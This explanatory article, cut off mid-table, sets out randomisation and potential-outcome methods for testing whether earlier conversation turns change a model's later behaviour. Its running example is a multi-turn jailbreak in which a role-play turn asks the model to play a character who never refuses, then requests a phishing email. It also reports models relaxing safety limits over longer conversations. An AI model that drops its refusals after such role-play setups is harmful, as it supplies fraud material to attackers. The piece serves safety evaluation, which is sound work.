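# Randomisation tests for whether earlier conversation turns change later AI behaviour

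## Multi-turn evaluations and the logic of a randomisation test

A multi-turn evaluation tests an AI model over a whole conversation instead of a single question. A tester, or a program playing the user, exchanges messages with the model for several rounds before anyone scores the conversation. Developers test this way because people use chat models in conversations, and because a model that refuses a harmful request at the start may comply when the same request comes in the fifth message. The earlier messages may have caused the change, or the model might have complied anyway. A randomisation test, an idea that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is one way to find out. The tester randomly chooses which conversations include the message suspected of changing the model's later behaviour, then calculates how often random assignment alone would produce a difference in that behaviour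 at least as large as the one observed.

Here, a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The history is all the conversation text the model receives before the current message.

### What multi-turn evaluations measure

*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), uses "multi-turn" only for interactions in which the model's behaviour at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones. This excludes a batch of separate questions on one topic. The survey divides multi-turn tests into static and interactive evaluations. In a static evaluation, the transcript is fixed in advance, so the model's reply does not affect what comes next. Most benchmarks in the family of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, are static. In an interactive evaluation, the next message depends on the model's reply.

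Large developers often run interactive safety tests. Anthropic (2026) first sent its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 600 single requests about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. It then ran longer conversations in which another AI model, playing a user, tried over several messages to get Haiku 5.5 to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to every harmful single request, and it behaved appropriately throughout 99% of the longer conversations when tested without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a larger model, explains how the company builds such tests. Policy experts specify the simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, an older Claude model writes messages to fit, and a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately from beginning to end.

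The gap between single-request and conversation scores does not show that earlier turns changed later behaviour. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave a harmless response to 99.30% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations. The requests and grading rubrics differ between the two tests, and a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If, hypothetically, every reply had a 95% chance of passing regardless of what came before it, about 60% of ten-reply conversations would pass throughout. Anthropic's reviewers did notice that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which is more suggestive of influence, but they had no matching conversations with a harmless history for comparison.

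Many multi-turn tests belong to red-teaming, which NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People often use the word for AI testing in general, which *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, criticises as misleading because red-teaming is one phase of a broader process. In the narrower sense relevant here, a red-teamer is looking for a failure and will usually choose the next message based on the last reply. One success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but not to show which of the preceding messages produced it.

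### Why a model "remembers" within a conversation

Each time the user writes, the software feeds a language model the whole conversation, ending with the new message, and the model continues the text. The model does not keep a memory between messages the way a person does. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who connect their programs to Claude, calls the interface "stateless" because the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same terms. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers so the developer does not have to resend it. The earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier input again with each new request in a stored conversation.

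The history can contain more than the visible messages, because some OpenAI models can also receive their own reasoning from earlier turns. A tester who wants two conversations to match must keep track of that reasoning too. Anthropic's guide tells developers that they may write Claude's side of the history themselves, so a tester can also invent earlier replies and observe what the model does next.

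A fresh conversation starts with an empty history, so by default nothing from the previous one can reach it. This makes experiments much easier, because the message one conversation receives cannot affect the result of another. Experiments at ride-hailing companies are harder, since a price shown to some drivers changes how the rest behave.

The consumer apps are an exception. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's apps save facts from a user's chats and bring them into new ones, and this memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a similar feature. A tester using the apps would have to pause Claude's memory and switch off its search of past chats, or use a temporary ChatGPT conversation with personalisation off. Even then, OpenAI may use limited safety-related context in rare,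 high-risk situations, and an evaluation full of harmful requests might well look like one. It is safer to run the experiment through the developer interface, where the tester supplies every word of the history.

### One loaded turn, one target question

The simplest experiment changes one earlier message and keeps the later question fixed. Suppose a tester suspects that role-play makes a model less likely to refuse. In the loaded turn, the tester asks the model to play a character who never says no. The neutral turn is a harmless request of about the same length, such as a request to summarise a weather report. Some turns later, the tester asks the model to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. This target question is worded identically in every conversation. The tester scores the answer 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses.

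The control arm includes a neutral turn, rather than just the target question, because any history might change the answer. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a question posed once in a fresh context, the same question followed by four neutral requests for elaboration with the history kept, and the question posed five times in separate fresh contexts. The repeats in fresh contexts are a good idea because they show how much the answers vary without any history, though the study had only 15 questions per model in the arm with history. This design measures the effect of having a conversation. To isolate the effect of a particular message, both arms need a history, and the histories should differ only in that message and whatever the model wrote in response to it.

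*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier answers shape its later ones, gives reason to expect such effects. It reports that order effects can arise inside the model and differ across models, later releases and system prompts, and it recommends testing for them explicitly. Because the effects can differ, a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Potential outcomes, carryover and non-anticipation

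Statisticians describe the experiment with potential outcomes, which are the scores a conversation would get under each message the tester might have sent. Each conversation has two. Y(1) is its score on the target question if it gets the loaded turn, and Y(0) is its score if it gets the neutral one. If Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, the role-play request turns a refusal into compliance. If the two scores are equal, the loaded turn changes nothing. If Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1, that would mean the request backfired and made the model more cautious.

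The tester observes only one of the two, because each conversation receives one message or the other. Random assignment addresses this problem. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) treats the potential outcomes as fixed but unknown numbers and the assignment as the only source of chance. The paper is about a company that switches a whole city between two pricing rules, so using its framework for AI conversations means applying it in a new setting. The approach makes no claim about a wider population of conversations. It also needs no theory of how the outcomes arise, which is useful for language models because nobody has a trustworthy theory of that kind for them. However, treating the outcomes as fixed sets aside the fact that a model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, which is itself a subject of dispute.

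An effect of an earlier assigned message on a later outcome is called carryover. The tester in the example is looking for carryover, which exists if Y(1) and Y(0) differ in any conversation. When several turns vary, the notation lists the assignments in order, so Y₃(1, 0, 1) is the score at turn three after a loaded, a neutral and a loaded message. The number of potential outcomes at each turn is double the number at the turn before, and *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) counts 14 in total over three steps.

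To limit that growth, Bojinov and colleagues assume a carryover horizon, m, the number of periods after which an earlier assignment no longer matters. If m is one, then Y₃(1, 0, 1) must equal Y₃(0, 0, 1), because the two differ only in the first message. For surge pricing, they cite evidence that the effect fades within an hour or two. There is no comparable reason to expect fading in a conversation, since the first message goes back into the model at every turn. Even if the software drops the oldest messages because the conversation has outgrown the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), those messages may have shaped later replies that the model still receives.

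Some researchers only want to remove carryover. *StochasT* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, uses a balanced Latin square, a design from crossover experiments. It runs a four-turn conversation in four orders, chosen so that every question appears once in each position and follows each of the others exactly once. This spreads the influence of the immediately preceding turn evenly across the questions. The design is sensible if the aim is a fair average score, but balancing carryover doesn't by itself detect it.

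Non-anticipation requires that later assignments cannot affect earlier outcomes. For example, Y₂(1, 0, 1) equals Y₂(1, 0, 0), because the tester records the second score before the third message arrives. Bojinov and colleagues argue that their design guarantees this because passengers do not know the next hour's price. The case is stronger for a language model, because it computes its reply from past text alone and the condition therefore holds by construction.

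Scoring can still violate this condition if a grader reads the complete transcript before marking the reply at turn two. A loaded message at turn three might then affect that mark, even though it had no effect on the reply. Showing the grader each reply with only the text that preceded it prevents this. Bojinov and Shephard also use "non-anticipating" for a second condition, which requires that the tester's choice of each message may depend on what has already happened but not on future outcomes.

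### Fisher's test by hand

Fisher's test begins with the sharp null, the hypothesis that no assignment changes any outcome. In the example, this means that Y(1) = Y(0) in every conversation. The test relies on a hypothesis this strong because it fills in every missing potential outcome. If the loaded turn never changes the score, the score the tester observed is also the score the other message would have produced.

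In a small example, a tester has eight conversations that open on different topics and end with the same target question. The tester picks four at random to receive the loaded turn and gives the other four the neutral one. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose the four. In this example, the draw gives the loaded turn to conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model complies in 1, 2 and 3 and refuses in the other five, so the compliance rate is three out of four after the loaded turn and none out of four after the neutral one.

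Under the sharp null, conversations 1, 2 and 3 would have ended in compliance whichever group they were in, and all three landed in the loaded group by chance. To work out how likely that was, the tester can go through the 70 possible draws, keeping the eight scores fixed and recomputing the difference each time.

| Complying conversations in the loaded group | Loaded rate minus neutral rate | Number of draws |
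|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.75 | 5 |
| 2 | +0.25 | 30 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 30 |
| 0 | −0.75 | 5 |

Five draws put all three complying conversations in the loaded group, one for each choice of the fourth member. No draw gives a larger difference. The one-sided p-value, the share of draws with a difference at least as large as the one observed, is therefore 5/70, or 0.071. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the tester cannot reject the sharp null.

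If the model had complied in all four loaded conversations and none of the neutral ones, only the actual draw would have produced so large a difference, and the p-value would be 1/70, or 0.014. With eight conversations, this is the only result with a p-value below 0.05. A tester who would also have counted an effect in the other direction would have to double both p-values, to 0.143 and 0.029.

Eight conversations are enough to teach the method but too few for most real questions. The p-value of 0.071 is weak evidence of carryover, not evidence that there is none. Doubling the experiment at the same compliance rates gives much stronger evidence. If the AI complies in six of eight loaded conversations and none of eight neutral ones, only 45 of the 12,870 possible draws put all six compliant conversations in the loaded group, and the p-value falls to 0.0035.

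Listing every possible draw soon becomes impractical, because forty conversations with twenty loaded allow about 138 billion. A computer can sample the draws instead. Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, describe the standard procedure, in which the analyst repeats the original lottery B times, counts the b repetitions whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, and reports (1 + b)/(1 + B). The 1 added to each count represents the actual assignment. With 999 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For any B, when the sharp null is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time.

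That guarantee comes from the random draw. It holds even with few conversations, scores that don't follow a bell curve, and no account of what goes on inside the model. But the repeated draws must follow the same rule as the original. If the tester had tossed a coin for each conversation instead of fixing the loaded group at four, there would have been 256 possible assignments, and the table above would not describe them. If the tester had picked the loaded conversations by hand, perhaps favouring topics where role-play seemed natural, the p-value would not be valid because there would be no random draw to repeat.

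Research on AI conversations has already used this reasoning, although for another purpose. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) runs the same scripts through two configurations of a system and takes the difference in score for each script. If the configurations are equivalent, swapping their labels only flips the sign of each difference, so the test uses random sign flips instead of random draws and is exact for a sharp null. But the study compares configurations, and each call to the underlying model contains only the current instruction and message, so it cannot show whether an earlier message in the model's history changed a later reply.

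### Neyman's question and the four approaches

A tester who rejects the sharp null can conclude that the loaded turn mattered in at least one conversation, but not by how much. Jerzy Neyman, whose 1923 work modern authors credit as an origin of this framework, asked instead how large the effect is on average. For the eight conversations, that is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can compute directly because half of the values are missing. The natural estimate is the difference between the two observed compliance rates, which is 0.75 in the first version of the example. Under random assignment this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over the possible draws. The average effect can be zero even when the sharp null is false, for example if the loaded turn tips two conversations into compliance and two others into refusal. Whether a tester should ask about the sharp null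 or the average effect is disputed.

Researchers can measure the influence of earlier turns in several ways. They can randomise whole conversations, as in the example, so that each conversation provides one assignment and one score. They can randomise the turns within a conversation, using methods from trading and ride-hailing. This gives many assignments per conversation but makes the effects of neighbouring messages harder to separate. They can also replay a recorded conversation with its history edited. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes the model's earlier messages but keeps the user's, so it leaves out any effect the changes would have had through the user's reactions.

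Or they can model the dependence between turns, for instance by assuming that earlier turns affect later ones only through some current state of the conversation. Bojinov and colleagues say of such outcome models in general that their estimates are precise when the assumptions hold but likely to be biased when they do not.

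## The case for randomising whole conversations

In the eight-conversation example, each conversation starts fresh, receives the loaded or the neutral turn at random, and provides one score on the target question. The argument for running this design on a larger scale is that carryover inside the conversation is the effect under study, so the tester doesn't have to trace it or guess how many turns it lasts. A loaded message at turn two may change the model's reply, then what a simulated user writes next, and then the reply after that. Y(1) is the score after everything that follows the loaded turn, and Y(0) is the score after everything that follows the neutral one, so a conversation has two potential outcomes whether it runs for three turns or thirty.

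The design requires that one conversation's message cannot change another conversation's score, a condition statisticians call no interference. New conversations run through the developer interface largely meet it. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, include no interference among the conditions under which a simple difference in means identifies the effect of assigning one kind of conversation instead of another. They measure the attitudes of people who talk to chatbots, but the same algebra applies when the outcome is the model's behaviour.

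Some AI research already treats whole sessions as units. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) compares 200 sessions in eight groups of 25, varying whether the model plays a psychotherapy client, how warm the interviewer is, and whether the model sees the earlier conversation. All sessions use the same questions in the same order, but the transcript builds up in half of them, while in the other half each question goes into a new conversation.

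### Why the estimate is right on average

Suppose there are n conversations. The tester picks n₁ of them at random for the loaded turn and gives the other n₀ the neutral one. Let Zᵢ be 1 if conversation i gets the loaded turn and 0 if it doesn't. The tester wants the average effect in these n conversations:

τ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

The estimate is the difference between the two observed means:

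τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ Zᵢ Yᵢ(1) − (1/n₀) Σ (1 − Zᵢ) Yᵢ(0)

The proof in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) takes only a few lines. The potential outcomes are fixed numbers, so Zᵢ is the only random quantity. Every conversation has the same chance of getting the loaded turn, so the average of Zᵢ over all possible draws is n₁/n, and the average of 1 − Zᵢ is n₀/n. Substituting these gives:

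E(τ̂) = (1/n₁)(n₁/n) Σ Yᵢ(1) − (1/n₀)(n₀/n) Σ Yᵢ(0) = τ

The proof makes no assumption about what happens within a conversation, so it holds however the turns depend on each other. It would fail if Yᵢ also depended on the messages that other conversations received, because a conversation would then have more than two potential outcomes.

### Neyman's variance and why it is too large

A tester runs the experiment once, so it matters how far a single estimate is likely to fall from the truth. Neyman worked this out for crop trials. Splawa-Neyman (1990), in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, the English translation of his 1923 paper, imagined one urn for each crop variety, with a ball for every plot showing what that variety would yield there. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes its balls vanish from the others, since a plot can grow only one variety.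 Replacing plots with conversations and varieties with messages gives the variance of the estimate:

var(τ̂) = S²(1)/n₁ + S²(0)/n₀ − S²(τ)/n

S²(1) is the variance of the scores that all n conversations would get after the loaded turn, and S²(0) is the same for the neutral turn. The tester can estimate both from the two arms. S²(τ) is the variance of the individual effects, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the data contain no direct information about it because nobody sees both scores for the same conversation. Neyman's estimator leaves this term out:

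V̂ = s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀

Here s₁² and s₀² are the variances observed in the two arms. A variance is never negative, so leaving out the subtracted term makes V̂ too large on average by S²(τ)/n. Statisticians call such an estimator conservative.

An example with four conversations shows the size of the error. Suppose the loaded turn would change A and B from refusal to compliance, while C and D would refuse either way, so the true average effect is 0.5. The tester adds the loaded turn to two of the four at random, which gives six possible pairs.

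| Conversations with the loaded turn | Number of draws | Estimated effect | V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of A and B, one of C and D | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates average 0.5, which matches the proof. Their true variance is 0.083, but V̂ averages 0.167, twice as much. V̂ is also zero in two of the six draws, which shows that it can be unreliable in tiny experiments. In the earlier example, where the model complied in three of four loaded conversations and none of four neutral ones, using V̂ gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.24. The upper end is impossible because the difference can't exceed 1, and the interval excludes zero even though Fisher's one-sided p-value was 0.071. Neyman's interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only in larger samples.

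The method works well with 100 conversations per arm. If the model complies in 60 loaded conversations and 40 neutral ones, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with an interval from 6.4 to 33.6. The tester can narrow the interval slightly when scores are yes/no. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) shows that if the average effect is strictly between zero and one, individual effects must vary by at least some minimum amount, so the tester can subtract |τ̂|(1 − |τ̂|)/(n − 1) from V̂. Here that narrows the interval by about 9%, to between 7.5 and 32.5 points.

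Conservative estimates of uncertainty can hide real effects. Neyman suspected that overly large standard deviations had often led people to dismiss real differences between crops as chance. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes the same point about drug side effects, where underreporting can hurt patients. Likewise, if a safety tester's interval is too wide, it may include zero even when the loaded turn does weaken the model's refusals.

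*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives two standard replies. The first is that if the effect is the same in every conversation, the missing term is zero and V̂ is the right size. This is rare with yes/no scores, because the loaded turn would have to change every score in the same way or change none of them. The second, more useful reply is that V̂ is also the right size if the conversations are a random sample from a much larger population and the tester wants the average effect in that population. But most testers write their scenarios or have a model generate them, and few could say what population they sampled.

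### What goes wrong when turns count as conversations

Scoring more replies in each conversation does not increase the number of random assignments. Suppose the tester in the eight-conversation example scores ten replies after the assigned turn instead of one, and the model complies every time in conversations 1, 2 and 3 and never in the others. The loaded arm then has 30 compliant replies out of 40, and the neutral arm has none out of 40. A test that treats the 80 replies as separately assigned gives a p-value of about one in ten trillion. But the tester randomly chose only one of the 70 possible assignments of conversations to arms, so the correct p-value is still 0.071.

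Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, the entity the researcher measures. The sample size is the number of experimental units. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated the parents and measured the offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies and the correct unit in only 22%, with too little information to judge the rest. The replies that follow a loaded turn are like the offspring of a treated parent.

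AI evaluations have the same problem when their questions come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust the usual formula for correlation between scores in the same group. The adjustment ranges from nothing, when scores within a group are unrelated, to counting each group as one observation, when they agree perfectly. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula.

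The right unit also depends on the claim. Suppose a tester builds 400 conversations on 20 topics and randomises each conversation separately. The shared topics do not invalidate a conclusion about those 400 conversations, but a conclusion about untested topics would rest on a sample of only 20 topics.

### Schessl's test of 202 conversations

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how much dependence between turns affects statistical tests on real AI conversations. The study covers 202 conversations between people and four AI products, with 11,639 pairs of user message and reply. Schessl calculated 66 metrics for each turn, such as vocabulary measures and running totals, and tested whether they were associated with labels such as whether a reply was manipulative. When the tests treated turns as independent, 65 of 113 associations were significant after allowing for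 multiple testing. After correction for dependence, 35 remained significant. The choice of unit can therefore change a conclusion substantially, but the study was not an experiment, so it cannot show that earlier turns changed later ones.

One part of the correction is an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n × (1 − ρₓρᵧ) / (1 + ρₓρᵧ)

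The two ρ values measure how strongly the metric and the label each correlate with their own value one turn earlier. Schessl's worked example has 200 turn pairs, with ρₓ = 0.8 and ρᵧ = 0.33. Their product is 0.264, so the effective sample size, n_eff, is 200 × 0.736/1.264, or about 116. A correlation of 0.15 has a p-value of 0.034 with 200 independent pairs and 0.11 with 116.

The formula depends on the product, so persistence in one series alone does little harm. In Schessl's simulations, the test that ignored dependence kept roughly its advertised error rate when at least one series had no persistence, but found nonexistent associations up to 70.6% of the time when both were persistent. A loaded turn assigned once per conversation is the worst case, because the assignment stays the same for every later turn, making that series as persistent as possible. With ρᵧ set to 1, the formula reduces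 the 200 pairs to about 22, which is still too high for a conversation that received only one assignment.

The other part of the correction, a bootstrap, eliminated the 30 associations. The formula alone would have kept all 65. The bootstrap repeatedly draws 202 conversations at random from the original 202, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation each time to see how often its sign changes. This also accounts for stable differences between conversations, which the formula misses. About 40% of the variation in the manipulation label was between conversations. The study doesn't isolate which kind of dependence caused the failures, but a tester who corrects only for resemblance between neighbouring turns could easily remain overconfident.

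The corpus is too narrow for its 46% failure rate to be a general estimate. All the conversations come from four German-speaking users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. An AI judge assigned the labels after reading a summary of the conversation and its own preceding labels, which may have made those labels more persistent from turn to turn. Schessl decided how to treat missing early values after seeing initial results, and the alternative treatment gives a failure rate of 36.1%. An association that fails the corrected test may still be real, because that test may have less power.

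On three public collections of human conversations, the same procedure removed 0%, 0% and 5.3% of the associations. This fits the formula, because the labels in those collections had little or no positive persistence. Schessl's evidence therefore supports the argument for counting conversations better than it supports any particular estimate of the damage from counting turns.

### The price in conversations

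If each conversation counts once, the tester needs a lot of them. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, and it carries over to comparing two histories for the same model. For unpaired scores with one answer each, the number needed per arm is:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (variance in arm 1 + variance in arm 2) / δ²

δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. A yes/no score near 50% has a variance of about 0.25, so the two arms add up to 0.5. To detect a rise in compliance from 50% to 55%, the tester needs 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 conversations per arm. If each conversation has five turns, that means generating 15,700 replies to get 3,140 scores.

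Doubling δ cuts the required sample to a quarter. Detecting a rise of 10 points takes about 390 conversations per arm, and detecting a rise of 20 points takes about 100, so a tester who only cares about dramatic failures needs relatively few conversations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can calculate the required sample size as well as clustered standard errors.

Asking the target question several times from the same finished history can also reduce the number of conversations needed. Miller illustrates this with questions whose chances of success are spread evenly between zero and one. If the chance of compliance varied across conversations in the same way, averaging ten answers per conversation would reduce the number needed from 1,570 to about 630 per arm. The ten answers must enter the analysis as one average, since counting them separately would be pseudoreplication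 again. Extra answers can lower the number only so far, because they reduce the noise within a conversation but not the differences between conversations.

### When conversations are not independent

Everything so far depends on conversations not affecting each other, and memory features can break that condition. If an app saves a fact from a loaded conversation, such as that the user likes characters who never refuse, that fact may enter every later conversation in both arms. Compliance could then rise in the neutral arm too, which would shrink the estimated effect.

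Saved memories can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put stored facts about a user into the instructions of 18 models, then asked questions to which those facts were irrelevant. The median failure rate was 53% for letting a memory from one area of life affect an answer about another, and 97% for siding with the user's stored beliefs. The researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that make models fail, so these rates don't measure how often memories cause such failures in ordinary use.

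Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, show that when interference between conversations is limited, the usual difference in means still approaches a meaningful quantity in large samples. That quantity is the effect of switching one conversation's message while the others keep theirs, averaged over all conversations and all possible random assignments. However, ordinary confidence intervals may be too narrow, and no method works if interference is unrestricted. A memory written in the first conversation and read in the next 3,000 comes close to that case.

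Sävje and colleagues point out that the sharp null in Fisher's test rules out effects on other units as well as on the treated unit. The test therefore remains valid when conversations share memory, but a small p-value no longer shows that the loaded turn had an effect within its own conversation. The effect may have come through a different one.

A tester who wants to study memory can randomise whole accounts, each with its own memory, and count accounts instead of conversations. The tester can also supply the memory as text in the prompt. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used no stored memory and kept every request independent. In its memory condition, the prompt included the simulated participant's own earlier trials. Supplying memory as text is better when it's feasible, because the tester controls exactly what the model remembers and keeps the larger sample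 that comes from counting conversations.

Randomising whole conversations is harder with long-running agents, which are AI systems that work on a task for hours or days, using tools and accumulating text as they go. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that this accumulation can shift both a model's stated beliefs and its choice of tools, so carryover is a concern. But an agent that has worked for a week provides only one unit, because it has a single history. The tester could start 20 copies and randomise an early message, but ten copies per arm would detect only a very large effect. The copies also interfere with each other if they share files or edit the same code.

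### One score cannot show which turn mattered

Even with perfect independence, the design measures only the effect of what it randomises. *When AI Takes the Couch* can compare sessions with and without a history, but a difference between them wouldn't show which earlier exchange was responsible. Fresh and Shin call such an assignment "coarse" because it combines several things that might matter.

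Changing only one message, as in the role-play example, avoids bundling several changes together but requires the tester to know which message to suspect. With ten suspect messages, the tester could run ten arms, each with a different loaded turn, and compare each with one neutral arm. Detecting a five-point shift in each would take eleven arms of 1,570 conversations each, or 17,270 in total, before any correction for testing ten hypotheses at once. This design would still miss a pair of messages that weaken the model only in combination.

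## The case for randomising turns within a conversation

A tester with ten suspect messages can put all ten in every conversation and toss a separate coin for each one to decide whether the model gets the loaded or the neutral version. About half of the conversations then contain the loaded version of any given message, so each of the ten comparisons uses every conversation. Detecting a five-point shift in each takes about 3,140 conversations, compared with 17,270 for eleven separate arms. The tester can also look for pairs of messages that work in combination, since roughly 785 conversations will have both the second and the seventh message loaded and another 785 will have both neutral. However, each comparison averages over the versions of the other nine messages, instead of testing one loaded message in an otherwise neutral history.

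The tester can also score every reply instead of only the last one. Each message then has to prompt a reply that can be scored. In the role-play example, the tester could end every message with a different harmful request and flip a coin each turn to decide whether a role-play instruction or a remark about the weather comes before it. A ten-turn conversation then provides ten random assignments and ten scores. Counting turns is no longer pseudoreplication, because each turn has its own coin flip.

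Grouping the replies by the coin toss at the same turn and comparing their scores gives the immediate effect of a loaded message. Grouping them by the toss one turn earlier gives the carryover, which is the message's effect on the next reply.

### Assignment paths

The sequence of coin tosses in a conversation is its assignment path. If each message has two versions, a conversation of T turns has 2ᵀ possible paths, which is 8 for three turns, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The tester observes only one of these paths. By Bojinov and Shephard's count, a ten-turn conversation has 2,046 potential outcomes, and the tester sees ten of them.

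Fisher's test needs only one path, and the tester now redraws that path instead of the loaded group. Because the 1,024 paths are equally likely, a single conversation can produce a p-value as low as 0.001, compared with a minimum of 0.014 for eight conversations with one assignment each. But the sharp null assumes there are no immediate effects or carryover, so a small p-value wouldn't show which of the two occurred.

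### Two ways of trading in ten markets

Bojinov and Shephard developed their method partly for AHL Partners, a London hedge fund that could give a large order for stock-index futures to either a human trader or an algorithm. For orders within a certain range of sizes, the fund chose between the two at random. The data cover 2,271 orders in ten markets during 2016. The outcome is slippage, or how much worse the fund's average price was than the market price. To protect its secrets, the fund labelled the methods A and B without revealing which was which.

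Each market is a single unit followed through time, much as a conversation is. The researchers pooled the ten markets and estimated that method B cost 1.11 basis points (hundredths of a percent) more per order than A (p = 0.010). They also tested whether the method used for one order affected the slippage of later orders. The pooled estimate was −0.33 for the next order (p = 0.396) and −0.49 for the one after that (p = 0.161). Two of the 20 single-market estimates of these delayed effects had p-values below 0.05, both in the same market, and chance alone would produce about one.

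The researchers were not surprised to find so little carryover, because financial returns are only modestly correlated over time. AI conversations probably have much more carryover, so a tester who applies the study's method to them should not expect the same result.

### Why the estimate is unbiased however long carryover lasts

Let Wₜ be 1 if turn t gets the loaded message and 0 if it gets the neutral one, and let pₜ be the probability of the loaded message at that turn. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each observed score by the probability of the assignment that produced it:

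τ̂ₜ = Wₜ Yₜ / pₜ − (1 − Wₜ) Yₜ / (1 − pₜ)

With a fair coin, this is twice the score if the message was loaded and minus twice the score if it was neutral. The aim is to estimate the current-turn effect:

τₜ = Yₜ(past, 1) − Yₜ(past, 0)

Here "past" stands for the assignments the tester actually made before turn t. When the tester tosses the coin for turn t, those assignments can no longer change, so only two potential outcomes are still possible. With probability pₜ, the estimator equals Yₜ(past, 1)/pₜ. With probability 1 − pₜ, it equals −Yₜ(past, 0)/(1 − pₜ). Its average is therefore:

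E(τ̂ₜ | past) = pₜ × Yₜ(past, 1)/pₜ − (1 − pₜ) × Yₜ(past, 0)/(1 − pₜ) = τₜ

The proof does not assume any limit on how long a message's influence lasts. The first message may still affect the AI's behaviour at turn 50, but both potential outcomes at turn 50 follow the same first message, so it cannot bias the comparison between them.

To get one estimate for the conversation, the tester averages τ̂ₜ over all turns. The error in each τ̂ₜ averages zero whatever happened before that turn, so errors at different turns are uncorrelated even if the scores are strongly correlated. The average therefore becomes more precise as the conversation gets longer.

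The proof requires the tester to know pₜ, which must be strictly between 0 and 1 given the past. pₜ can vary from turn to turn. In July 2016, AHL cut the probability of method B from 50% to 25% in three markets, and from then on the estimator multiplied the slippage of B's orders in those markets by four instead of two. pₜ can also depend on the model's earlier replies, although adaptive prompting causes other problems.

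A practical weakness of the estimator is that it divides by the expected number of loaded turns rather than the actual number. In one of AHL's markets, B's average slippage was 0.76 basis points lower than A's, but the estimate was −1.80, largely because 85 orders went to A and only 64 to B. Similarly, if a model complies with all ten requests in a conversation and the coin produces six loaded turns and four neutral ones, the estimated effect is (12 − 8)/10, or 0.4, even though the loaded message changed nothing. Bojinov and Shephard suggest first subtracting a prediction, such as the previous turn's score, from each score. If the model always complies, the differences are all zero, so the estimate is zero too. The proof holds only if the tester fixes the prediction before tossing the coin.

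A deeper limitation is that the current-turn effect depends on which earlier turns the coin happened to assign. If role-play only weakens a model that has already seen some role-play, the effect will be small in a conversation with few loaded turns and large in one with many, and both estimates can be right. Fresh and Shin propose randomising single messages inside AI-mediated conversations, which is the closest existing adaptation of this approach. They call the result a "local" effect for the same reason, and suggest grouping similar histories and estimating the effect in each group. A safety tester could, for example, separate turns that follow a refusal from turns that don't.

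The same estimator can measure carryover. The effect of the message at turn t − 1 on the score at turn t, averaged over the two versions of the present message, is:

½[Yₜ(past, 1, 0) − Yₜ(past, 0, 0)] + ½[Yₜ(past, 1, 1) − Yₜ(past, 0, 1)]

With fair coins, the tester again doubles each score and takes the sign from the toss one turn earlier. The multiplier is the same for effects that appear two, five or nine turns later, and the tester still doesn't need to assume anything about when carryover ends.

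### One conversation, three answers

An unbiased estimate of the current-turn effect can still mislead a tester who wants to know what happens when every message is loaded. Suppose a grader scores each reply between 0 and 1 for how fully it complies, and the scores follow this rule:

score = a + 0.10 × present assignment + 0.20 × previous assignment

A loaded message therefore raises the score by 0.10 on the same turn and by 0.20 on the next turn. From the second turn on, the score can take four values.

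| Previous message | Present message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | a |
| Neutral | Loaded | a + 0.10 |
| Loaded | Neutral | a + 0.20 |
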